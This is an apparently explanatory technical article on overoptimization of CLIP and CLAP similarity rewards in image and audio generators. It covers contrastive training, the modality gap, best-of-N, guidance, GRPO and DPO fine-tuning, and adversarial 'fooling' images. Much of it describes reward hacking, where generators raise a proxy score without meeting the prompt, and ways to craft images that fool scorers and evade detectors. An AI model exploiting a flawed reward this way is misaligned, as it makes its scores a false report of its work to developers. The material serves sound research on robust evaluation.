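# Overoptimization of CLIP and CLAP similarity in image and audio generators

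## What CLIP and CLAP similarity measure, and what overoptimization means

In *FASTER*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) edited a picture by changing it to raise its CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image matches a text. When they tried to add sunglasses this way, the score rose but no sunglasses appeared.

CLIP is a pair of neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. The two embeddings point in similar directions when the text describes the image. CLAP does the same for sounds and their descriptions. The similarity between two embeddings serves as a score for how well the text matches the image or sound. Developers of image and audio generators can use this score to choose the best of many candidates, steer a generator while it works, or retrain it. This often gives better matches,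 but optimizing the score too far, known as overoptimization, gives outputs that score very well and do not match the prompt. This happens because of how CLIP and CLAP learn.

### Contrastive training

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the web and trained both networks from scratch, 32,768 pairs at a time. With a batch of N pairs, one training step runs like this:

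1. The image encoder computes an embedding for each of the N images, and the text encoder computes one for each of the N texts. Every embedding is then rescaled to length 1.
2. The dot product of each image embedding with each text embedding fills an N × N table. The N true pairs sit on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches.
3. Each row becomes a multiple-choice question: which of these N texts came with this image? A softmax turns the row's similarities into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. Each column becomes the reverse question, which image came with this text.
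4. Gradient descent adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two losses.

Written out for image i, where s_ij is the similarity between image i and text j, the first loss is

loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. CLIP learns it during training, starting from 0.07. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that it ends at 0.01, which makes small differences count for a lot. Suppose that every true pair in a batch of 32,768 has a similarity of 0.30 and every mismatch has 0.15. The right answer then outweighs each wrong one by a factor of exp(15), about 3.3 million, and its probability is 99%. Because the loss depends on the margin over the alternatives in the batch, it is already nearly zero, and training does little to push true pairs from 0.30 toward 1.

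Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022) applied CLIP's method to sound in *CLAP*. Their audio encoder takes the spectrogram of a clip cut or padded to five seconds, which shows how loud each frequency is from moment to moment. The table, the diagonal and the two-sided loss are the same as in CLIP, but the training data were only 128,010 pairs from four collections of captioned sounds, about one for every 3,000 of CLIP's. Those captions mostly describe sound events and scenes and rarely what a voice expresses. Without further training, the model reached 82.6% accuracy on a standard set of environmental sounds, but only 17.8% on one test of emotion in speech, where guessing gets 16.7%.

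### The cosine and CLIPScore

The similarity in the table is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. CLIP uses much less of that range in practice. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, never saw a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and their values ran from roughly 0 to 0.4. They stretched the scale to make it easier to read:

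CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(u, v), 0)

A cosine of 0.30 gives a CLIPScore of 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75, but not every paper applies the factor of 2.5. Zhou and colleagues report CLIPScores between about 0.16 and 0.35 for edited images. These only make sense as plain cosines, because dividing them by 2.5 would give values typical of images with the wrong caption.

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP to score ten famous paintings against their titles and artists. Each painting had a cosine similarity between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title and between 0.03 and 0.20 with the titles of the other nine. Every correct title therefore scored higher than every wrong one, although even the correct titles scored less than a third of the theoretical maximum of 1.

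Hessel and colleagues proposed CLIPScore for judging image captions, and it works well for that. On a set of 17,000 expert ratings, its rank correlation with the experts was 0.512. The best earlier metric reached 0.501 and needed several human-written reference captions per image, while CLIPScore needs none. However, these tests varied the captions for a fixed image, whereas a generator is given a fixed prompt and can produce any image.

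### Inputs that training never covered

The loss depends only on the pairs in the batch, so training fixes how scores compare among real images and real texts. It does not fix the absolute level of the score, because adding 0.2 to every entry of the N × N table would multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leave the loss unchanged.

If a single image's similarity with every text is too high by the same amount, the row loss, which measures how well the model picks the right text for that image, does not change, again because the extra amount cancels. The column loss, which measures how well the model picks the right image for each text, goes up because the image now competes with the right image for every other text. Gradient descent then pushes the image's scores back down. This correction works only for images that turn up in training. CLIP was trained on photographs,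 drawings, screenshots and other images that people post with text, and the only alteration that Radford and colleagues made to them was a random square crop. No training batch contains images that an optimizer has altered pixel by pixel to raise their scores, so nothing in the training objective limits how high those images score. The same is true of sounds in CLAP, whose much smaller training set leaves far more sounds uncovered.

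This argument from the form of the loss shows that wrong high scores are possible, but not that they are common. Freiberger and colleagues included a picture of random noise alongside their paintings, and it scored between 0.12 and 0.18 on the ten titles, about the same as a painting that doesn't match the title. An image does not score high merely because it is strange, so a person or an algorithm has to search for the exceptions.

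### The modality gap

True matches between images and captions also score well below the maximum possible similarity. Liang and colleagues ran 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP and found that the image and text embeddings occupied completely separate regions of a sphere of radius 1, with their centres 0.82 apart. They named this separation the modality gap and also found it in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

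The gap limits how high the average cosine of true pairs can be. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine). The average squared distance between matched embeddings cannot be smaller than the squared distance between the two centres, which is 0.82², or about 0.67. The average cosine therefore cannot exceed 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66. Real pairs score around 0.3, well below that limit. The gap accounts for part of the shortfall, and the rest comes from differences between individual images and their captions that no single shift applied to all pairs would remove.

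Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues pointed to the starting conditions. An untrained network's outputs crowd into a narrow cone (pairs of embeddings from a randomly initialized image network had an average cosine similarity of 0.99), two networks start in different cones, and contrastive training then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation that removed the proposed causes and still ended with a gap, and concludes that contrastive training itself is responsible. In perhaps the cleanest experiment, reported in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no second modality and no initial gap. The two sets of embeddings separated almost at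 once at a temperature of 0.01, but the effect went away at high temperatures. They argue that the denominator of the loss shrinks when one encoder's outputs move away from the other's, which can happen because the encoders don't share weights.

Closing the modality gap afterwards can make the model worse at its ordinary tasks. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two attempts in which experiments showed that this could happen. The first shifted one set of embeddings toward the other, and the second deleted the few dimensions that drive the gap.

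For anyone who optimizes the score, the cause of the gap between image and text embeddings matters less than the room it leaves for higher scores. Freiberger and colleagues reasoned that if genuine images reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with their captions, an image unlike any genuine one might lie closer to a caption's embedding than the picture the caption describes. They searched for such images and found them. Reducing the gap made these images less effective, which fits the explanation but does not prove that the gap is the only cause.

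### Similarity as a reward

Developers use the score as a training target mostly because it is easy to get. It needs no human labels, only the prompt and the output. It is also fast to compute. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. Because both encoders are neural networks, the score is differentiable, which means a computer can work out how to change each pixel of a picture to raise it. Human raters can't provide that information. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists several training methods that use CLIP as a reward, alone or in a mixture. Popular scorers such as HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP further trained on human preferences.

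Many of these generators are diffusion or flow models. As *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes, developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images in many small steps and teaching a network to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt as an extra input. Developers train the closely related flow model on blends of an image and noise, (1 − t) × image + t × noise for t between 0 and 1. It learns a velocity, the direction in which the blend moves as t changes. Following that velocity from t = 1 back to t = 0 turns noise into an image. Audio generators can work the same way on a representation of sound.

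When developers raise similarity to get outputs that people would call a good match, they are using it as a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for their true objective. Hong and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that optimizing an imperfect proxy makes performance on the true objective worse, because the generator raises its score by exploiting the proxy's flaws. When the proxy is used only to choose among finished samples, the same failure is called verifier hacking. In overoptimization, the proxy score and performance on the true objective improve together at first, then performance on the true objective levels off, and finally it gets worse as the proxy score keeps rising.

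Hong and colleagues saw this divergence when they trained the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS, one of the scorers built on CLIP. HPS and a separate aesthetic score rose, while measures of whether the picture contained what the prompt described fell. The pictures became vivid and oversaturated, and the metrics collapsed soon after 1,200 training steps. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern with ImageReward, another model of human preference. At their strongest reward setting, ImageReward was barely higher than at moderate settings, but three scores they had not optimized, including CLIPScore, got worse as the edit progressed. Their plot averages three pictures from one run per setting, so it illustrates the pattern but is little evidence of how often it occurs. The sunglasses edit is slightly different because the optimizer raised the score without ever making the requested change, so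 there was no early improvement to lose.

Overoptimization appeared early in image editing with CLIP. *No Token Left Behind* (2022) repeats an observation from earlier work that such edits often converge to results that do not reflect the meaning of the text.

Overoptimization differs from ordinary inaccuracy in a score. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on FOIL, a dataset that Shekhar and colleagues built in 2017 by swapping one noun phrase in a true caption for a plausible wrong one. CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. CLAP's near-chance result on emotional speech is the same kind of error. Neither test involved any optimization. Errors like these add noise, but a developer who picks the higher-scoring of two ordinary pictures will still get a better picture on average than by choosing at random.

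A good correlation between CLIP or CLAP scores and human ratings on ordinary outputs is weak evidence about what happens once a generator starts to optimize the score. Suppose 10,000 ordinary pictures have scores between 0.05 and 0.35 that follow human judgement fairly well, and we add one meaningless texture that scores 0.50. The correlation hardly changes, and a picture drawn at random is almost certainly not the texture, but an algorithm that looks for the highest score returns the texture every time.

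## How a generator is pushed toward a higher similarity score

Developers use the similarity score in four ways. They pick the highest-scoring of several finished samples, follow the score's gradient while generating a sample, retrain the generator with the score as its reward, or retrain it on pairs of high- and low-scoring samples. The method affects overoptimization because it determines which outputs the optimizer can reach.

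### Best-of-N and other searches

In best-of-N, a developer generates N samples for one prompt, each from a different random starting noise, and keeps the one with the highest score. The generator doesn't change, so it could have produced the chosen sample anyway. The method needs only the value of the score, not its gradient.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this random search and compares it with two more local methods. Zero-order search starts from one noise sample, tries several others a fixed distance away, moves to the one whose image scores best and repeats. Search over paths adds fresh noise to partly denoised images, denoises them a little further than before, keeps the best-scoring ones and repeats until the images are finished.

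Ma and colleagues tested all three search methods on the image generator FLUX.1-dev, using 200 prompts and a budget of about 96 images per prompt. When they selected images by CLIPScore, random search raised the score from 0.71 to 0.82, or from about 0.28 to 0.33 as a plain cosine, and the two local methods reached 0.81. With random search, ImageReward also rose from 0.97 to 1.22, and the average rating from a language model not used in the search rose from 84.3 to 86.2 out of 100. Only the aesthetic score fell, from 5.79 to 5.68, so selecting on CLIP mostly helped at this budget. In a simpler test with object classes instead of prompts, selecting with CLIP made the images less varied as the search grew, an effect they named verifier hacking.

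CLIP's picks may become less realistic at larger N. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) shows the images that five reward models picked from sets of 16, 64 and 256, and describes some of CLIP's picks from the larger sets as arguably less realistic. This is weak evidence because it is a judgement about a few example pictures.

### Gradient ascent and guidance

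Gradient ascent starts from a picture x and the prompt's embedding v. Each step changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the cosine between v and the picture's embedding u(x):

x ← x + η ∇ₓ cos(u(x), v)

Here η is the step size. Repeating the update many times produces a single altered picture. The optimizer can change the pixels directly, without a generator, or it can change a latent code, a compact set of numbers from which a decoder builds the picture. The early text-to-image system VQGAN-CLIP changed a latent code. The same procedure works on sounds with CLAP.

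In the failed sunglasses edit by Zhou and colleagues, CLIPScore rose from 0.223 to 0.356, while a different method that did produce sunglasses scored only 0.271.

Guidance applies the gradient while a diffusion or flow model is still at work. A typical step goes like this:

1. The model predicts the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. CLIP scores that prediction against the prompt.
3. The computer traces the gradient of the score back to the noisy image.
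4. The sampler adds a multiple of this gradient to its ordinary denoising step.

The prompt, a starting noise and a guidance strength λ go in. Only the sampling path changes, and one image comes out. In theory, guidance should draw samples from the distribution

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(λ r(x))

where p_ref is the reference model, meaning the original generator, and r is the score. An image's original probability thus still counts, and a very improbable image needs a very high score to make up for it.

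Practical guidance doesn't achieve this. The correct push depends on an average of exp(λr) over every finished image that the current noisy one could become, and most methods estimate it from one or a few. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) works out the effect in a toy case where a bell curve replaces the distribution of images and the reward is minus the squared distance to a target. If λ times the variance of the bell curve is 1, exact guidance moves the average two thirds of the way to the target and leaves a third of the variance. Guidance with a one-sample estimate moves the average about 8% past the target and leaves 14% of the variance. Using more samples per step reduces the error very slowly. The reward in this case has no flaws, so the overshoot comes entirely from the approximation. A real CLIP score would add its own errors.

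### Fine-tuning on the score

Fine-tuning uses a set of prompts to change the generator's weights. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each image takes the same amount to generate as before. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of training start to save compute over best-of-16 after about 134,000 prompts.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the training methods by whether they require the score's gradient or only its value. DRaFT and ReFL require the gradient, which they backpropagate through the finished image and the sampler into the weights. A version of DRaFT that uses less compute backpropagates through only the last K denoising steps. Policy-gradient methods generate samples and change the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more probable. They require only the score's value, so they also work with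 a score that has no usable gradient, such as an object detector's decision. The gradient-based estimates vary little but are badly biased at the early, noisy steps, whereas the estimates from score values are unbiased but become noisier toward the end of sampling.

The most popular policy-gradient method is now Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers first developed for language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on versions for image, video, sound and other generators since mid-2025. For a prompt c, the current generator produces G samples o₁ to o_G with scores r₁ to r_G. Each sample's advantage is its score relative to its group:

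A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training then adjusts the weights θ to maximize

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) ]

where ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | c) / π_old(o_i | c) compares the sample's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that generated it. A positive advantage pushes the ratio up and a negative one pushes it down. The clip removes the incentive to push it further than ε in one update. It does not limit the total change, because the next round treats the updated weights as the old ones. Many versions therefore also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

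After the starting noise, a flow model's sampler is deterministic, so it makes no random choices whose probabilities training could raise. Flow-GRPO, the first version for these models, adds a little noise at every step, which makes each step a random draw with a known probability. Only the finished image is scored, and every step receives the same advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give tiny differences in CLIP score as much weight as large ones. Suppose four pictures of the same prompt have cosines of 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.32. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, exactly what they would be if the differences were ten times larger. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that CLIP scores vary very little within a prompt, and argues that the division makes training optimize meaningless differences.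 Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) note in *CANDOR* that Flow-GRPO's code instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts, so a group with nearly equal scores should have less influence. *AR-GRPO* (2025) deals with small differences by rounding CLIP scores to three levels. In that experiment the CLIP reward stayed fairly flat during training while HPSv2, another reward in the mixture, rose clearly, so adding CLIP to a training objective does not guarantee much pressure to raise the CLIP score.

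### Preference pairs and DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces the numerical reward with comparisons. A developer generates several samples per prompt, scores them, and labels the highest the winner and the lowest the loser. The developer then trains the generator on these pairs, which updates its weights. *TangoFlux* (2024) ranks audio samples by CLAP score to create such pairs, and *DRAGON* (2025) uses pairwise CLAP comparisons to build sets of positive and negative examples for music.

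The loss comes from a problem in which the generator should earn a high reward r while staying close to the reference model:

maximize E[r(x, c)] − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

KL here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) derives the solution:

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z(c)

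This is the distribution that guidance aims for, with 1/β in place of λ. The number Z(c) makes the probabilities sum to 1, and nobody can compute it for images. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward, which gives r = β ln(p*/p_ref) + β ln Z(c). In the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, Z(c) cancels. If the probability that the winner x_w beats the loser x_l is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss becomes

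loss = −ln σ( β ln[p_θ(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c)] − β ln[p_θ(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c)] )

Lowering the DPO loss makes the winning sample more probable relative to the losing one than it was under the reference model. Calculating these probabilities takes a lot of compute for diffusion models, so their versions of DPO compare how accurately the new and reference models denoise each sample.

The loss uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair at 0.310 and 0.305 counts as much as one at 0.35 and 0.15. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring samples makes it less likely that noise decided the order, but if CLIP overrates one of the samples, that sample becomes the winner.

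### What each route can exploit

Selection can exploit a flaw in the score only if the generator produces a sample that has it. Suppose one sample in 10,000 is an image whose CLIP score is far too high. Best-of-16 then has a 0.16% chance of drawing one, best-of-256 has a 2.5% chance, and the chance reaches 50% at about 7,000 samples. Ma and colleagues similarly point out that search doesn't change the generator, so each selected image is still one of its normal outputs. In their results, the aesthetic score fell by only about 2%.

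Gradient ascent on pixels can reach almost any picture, including the altered images that CLIP never saw in training. Optimizing a latent code restricts the search to images the decoder can produce. Guidance is less restrictive than a latent code but more restrictive than gradient ascent on pixels, and its strength determines how much the output still depends on what the generator learned in training.

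Fine-tuning begins with samples that the generator already makes, but each update changes the distribution from which the next samples come, so an output that was once rare can become common. Bhatnagar measured this by comparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that others had trained with Flow-GRPO, using an object detector's output as the reward. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the original had failed in 128 tries each. With 1,024 tries, the original solved half of them. The reward was not CLIP and the pictures were correct, but the same process should also amplify a rare output that wrongly receives a high score.

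The weights are shared across prompts, so an exploit can spread to all of them and remain after training. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes a Flow-GRPO model that was trained to render text and filled its images with more and more lettering until the rest of the scene collapsed. Training with another method, DanceGRPO, left horizontal and vertical stripes in the images. For CLIP itself, Ma and colleagues cite a finding by Clark and colleagues that extensive fine-tuning on CLIP or aesthetic rewards can make a generator produce only one kind of high-scoring image.

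With DPO, the first set of pairs contains only outputs from the original generator. If the developer draws new pairs from the updated model, the range of outputs widens from round to round, as it does in GRPO.

### Measuring optimization pressure

The usual measure of how hard a method has optimized is the KL divergence of the optimized generator π from the reference model:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{x∼π}[ ln( π(x) / π_ref(x) ) ]

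The KL divergence is 0 if tuning hasn't changed the generator. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. One nat means that the tuned generator's outputs are, in the geometric average, e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as they were before tuning.

For best-of-N there is a simple formula. Give each possible sample a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of ordinary samples that score lower. Ranks of ordinary samples are spread evenly. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1), so its KL divergence is the average of ln N + (N − 1) ln u. Under that density the average of ln u is −1/N, which gives

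KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

| N | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |

Pressure therefore grows slowly, since doubling the number of samples at large N adds only about 0.7 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. For instance, a generator with only two equally likely outputs can never exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. The formula is close to the true value when samples rarely repeat, as is normal for images and sounds.

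Fine-tuned diffusion models have no such formula. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) instead uses an upper bound on the KL divergence, the sum of the KL divergences at each denoising step. KL isn't very useful for a picture made by gradient ascent on pixels, because no generator produced the picture. The amount of optimization has to be measured by the number of steps or the distance from the starting picture.

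### Overoptimization curves from language models

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from text generation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to see how true quality changes as optimization continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called it the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used the labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-type language models against the proxies and measured how the gold reward changed.

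It rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N
- R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000 and then found that it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker.

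The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). In a toy example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at N = 148. Best-of-16 achieves a gain of 0.90. The gain returns to zero only at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. With these constants, choosing an N somewhat too large reduces the gain only slightly.

The curves do not allow a fair comparison between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against treating equal KL as equal optimization. They think the gold reward falls mainly because optimization leads to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores stop tracking quality. CLIP and CLAP have the same weakness. Simple random noise would not explain the fall, because selecting on the gold reward plus such noise would bring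 smaller gains than expected but never a loss.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds, in theory and in tests with newer language models, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL budget. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit on this gain by only about 40%. The paper also cites evidence of the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO.

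No one appears to have published such a fit for CLIP or CLAP rewards. In the random search by Ma and colleagues, an independent rating was still above its starting value at about 3.6 nats, but that is only one point. *GRPO-Guard* shows gold scores for image generators dropping sharply, but it plots proxy and gold scores against training progress instead of KL. Without values of α and β for CLIP or CLAP, a developer can't use Gao and colleagues' curves to work out how large an N is safe.

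## Images with adversarial textures

Thousands of pixel changes, each too small to notice, can give a picture a higher CLIP score than an image that actually matches the text. People see either the same picture as before or a meaningless texture. These adversarial images appear mainly when an optimizer follows the score's gradient.

### How small changes add up

Many CLIP image encoders take a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. Scale each number to run from 0 to 1, and let g_i be the gradient of the similarity score with respect to number i. If each number changes by a small amount δ_i, the score changes by about

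Δs ≈ Σ_i g_i δ_i

Now suppose no number may change by more than ε. The increase is largest when every number moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the score:

Δs ≈ ε Σ_i |g_i|

In a toy example, the mean absolute gradient is 0.0001 and ε is 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing a single value by ε adds less than two millionths to the score on average, but changing all of them adds 150,528 × 0.0001 × 4/255, or about 0.24, with little visible difference. That would raise a mismatched picture's score from 0.15 to 0.39, which is higher than any of the famous paintings scored with its own title.

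Random changes of the same size barely affect the score because their contributions mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the score typically moves by only about 0.24/√150,528, or 0.0006. This helps explain why best-of-N rarely finds adversarial images, whereas gradient ascent finds them easily.

The toy model treats the gradient as constant. In a real encoder the gradient shifts as the picture changes, so optimizers usually take many small steps and recompute it each time. The toy model still seems to give the right order of magnitude. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) scored unedited pictures from an image-editing benchmark against texts describing the requested edits. Changing each value by at most 2/255 raised the average score from 0.274 to 0.355, an increase of 0.08, compared with the 0.12 that the toy model predicts.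 The same treatment raised the score of random noise from 0.203 to 0.304, about the same as the 0.303 for pictures that an editing system had actually edited.

### Early observations

Developers ran into this problem as soon as they began to make pictures by optimizing CLIP scores. CLIPDraw, a 2021 system by Frans, Soros and Witkowski, draws by adjusting the shapes of curves until CLIP gives the drawing a high score. The CLIPDraw paper, as quoted in *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023), warned that without extra precautions such methods often produce "adversarial images that fulfill the numerical objective but are unrecognizable to humans".

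Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) used two case studies in *FuseDream* to show how this happens. In the first, they altered a photograph with the fast gradient sign method, which takes the same step as the toy calculation, moving every value by a small fixed amount in the direction its gradient indicates. The result looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher CLIP score.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues optimized the latent code of BigGAN, an image generator trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They started from a code that produced a dog and used the prompt "A photo of a cat". The CLIP score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. When they started from the same dog and optimized a more robust version of the score, the dog soon became a white cat, and the ordinary CLIP score rose by a similar amount. BigGAN could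 therefore produce a cat that scored about as high, but the gradient of the ordinary score led to a nearby picture that scored the same without showing one.

The dog image failed even though BigGAN's decoder restricted the search to pictures that the generator can produce. These are two selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often the failure happens.

### One picture for many prompts

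Freiberger and colleagues tested whether a single picture could outscore the true matches for many prompts at once. For a picture x and targeted prompts with embeddings v_1 to v_n, they maximized the lowest of the similarities:

max over x of min_k cos(u(x), v_k)

With the minimum, each step targets the prompt that currently scores worst. With an average, the optimizer could have done very well on a few prompts and poorly on the rest.

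They ran this search from random pixels and from an existing picture, where each pixel value could change by at most 15/255. A third version replaced gradients with an evolutionary search over the 7,056 numbers that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns into a picture, and it scored about 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds. The targets were the ten titles of famous paintings from the earlier comparison and, in a separate experiment, 25 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

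| Search | Cosine with the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 targeted classes | Photographs outscored, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from random pixels | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9% | 87.3% |
| Gradient, from an existing picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Evolutionary, through a decoder | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9% | 74.0% |

The picture that started from random pixels is unrecognizable but scored at least 0.54 on all ten titles, while no painting scored above 0.33 on its own title. The altered existing picture has visible unnatural patterns but still looks like an ordinary image.

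The last column of the table is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who trains a generator on CLIP scores, because it shows that the pictures outscored most of the photographs from 975 classes the optimizer never used. Freiberger and colleagues suspected this happened because many ImageNet classes are related in meaning. To check, they optimized pictures for half of the terms under a word such as "dog" or "vegetable". The pictures usually scored only slightly lower on the other half. An exploit found with one prompt can therefore work on similar prompts.

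The evolutionary search did worst, but its results still show that withholding the gradient does not prevent the problem. It needed more than half a million scored pictures for the ten titles, far more than a developer would normally draw in best-of-N. Unlike best-of-N, it could also use the results of one round to choose candidates for the next.

Fooling CLIP on many prompts takes larger changes to the image than fooling it on one. Limiting the changes to 10/255 or less gave poor results for many prompts, whereas 2/255 was enough for Ganz and Elad's single prompts. The CLIP embedding of one altered picture had a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with that of the original, although people would see the two as much the same image.

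Other encoders share this weakness. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that also learn to match images with text, scored the fooling pictures higher than real photographs. A version of CLIP with an older type of image network did somewhat better, scoring the fooling pictures about the same as real ones.

Freiberger and colleagues also tested the link with the modality gap by moving the image and text embeddings part of the way toward each other, by an amount chosen to keep CLIP's accuracy. Fooling pictures made for the original model then outscored at most 3.2% of the photographs in the targeted classes, but new pictures optimized against the adjusted model outscored between 39% and 63%. The adjustment helped, but the first result greatly overstates how much, because the old pictures were made for a different score. A defence against a generator that keeps training has to be tested with pictures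 optimized against the defended model.

They also trained a classifier to detect the altered pictures, and it was right 99% of the time on a test set in which half the pictures were altered. However, the training and test pictures came from the same search method. A generator rewarded for evading the classifier as well as for its CLIP score could learn to avoid the patterns the classifier detects.

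### The sunglasses edit

The problem persists in newer generators and editing methods. The failed sunglasses edit by Zhou and colleagues had a higher CLIPScore than the one that did show sunglasses, so a developer choosing by that score would have kept the wrong picture.

Their method trains a small network for each picture. The network moves the picture's latent code, and the gradient of the reward passes back through the decoder. The objective also includes a cost for moving away from the original:

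reward − (α/β) × ½‖y − s‖²

Here s is the original latent code, y is the edited one, and α and β set the relative importance of preserving the picture and raising the reward. The formula helps keep a person's face the same, but it gives little protection against adversarial changes, which can be very small. It may even make them more likely than real sunglasses, which require a larger change. This is an inference from the formula, and the example alone does not establish why the score rose.

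To get the sunglasses, Zhou and colleagues added a second reward that comes from the image generator instead of CLIP. They mix a lot of noise into the edited picture and run the generator on it twice, once with a description of the original picture and once with a description of the desired one. The reward is

E[ ln p(noisy picture | desired description) − ln p(noisy picture | original description) ]

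which is high when the desired description makes the noisy picture more probable than the original description does. The difference between the generator's two predictions gives the gradient directly, without backpropagation through the generator. They chose high noise levels because earlier work had found that the prompt mostly influences content and layout at that stage. Heavy noise probably also hides fine textures, which would make this reward harder to raise with tiny changes.

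Zhou and colleagues also compared seven methods on 300 text-guided edits of faces. Their method had an average CLIPScore of 0.354, far above the next best at 0.265. Its edits also scored highest on ImageReward, which they had not optimized on this task, but second from last on HPSv2, which they had not optimized either. The failed sunglasses edit had a CLIPScore of 0.356, about the same as their method's average, so the failure could not be detected from its CLIPScore.

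### Averaging over crops and distortions

The most common precaution is to score many altered copies of the picture instead of the picture itself. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, did this at every step:

1. The decoder turns the current latent code into a picture.
2. The program takes many random crops of the picture and flips them, tilts them, shifts their colours or adds noise.
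3. CLIP scores every copy against the prompt.
4. The program averages the losses and passes the gradient back to the latent code.

They averaged the gradient over altered copies of the picture because the gradient from a single picture is noisy. A cat is still a cat after a flip or a change of colour, so averaging keeps the part of the gradient that concerns the cat and reduces the rest. A crop can cut out an important object, but they found that this caused no trouble in practice.

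Liu and colleagues used the same idea explicitly as a defence and named the averaged score AugCLIP. For a text T and an image I, it is

s_AugCLIP(T, I) = E_{I′ ∼ π(·|I)} [ s_CLIP(T, I′) ]

where π(·|I) is the distribution of randomly altered copies of I. Their alterations changed the colours, position and size of the image or blanked out part of it. In practice, a program estimates the expectation from a limited number of copies.

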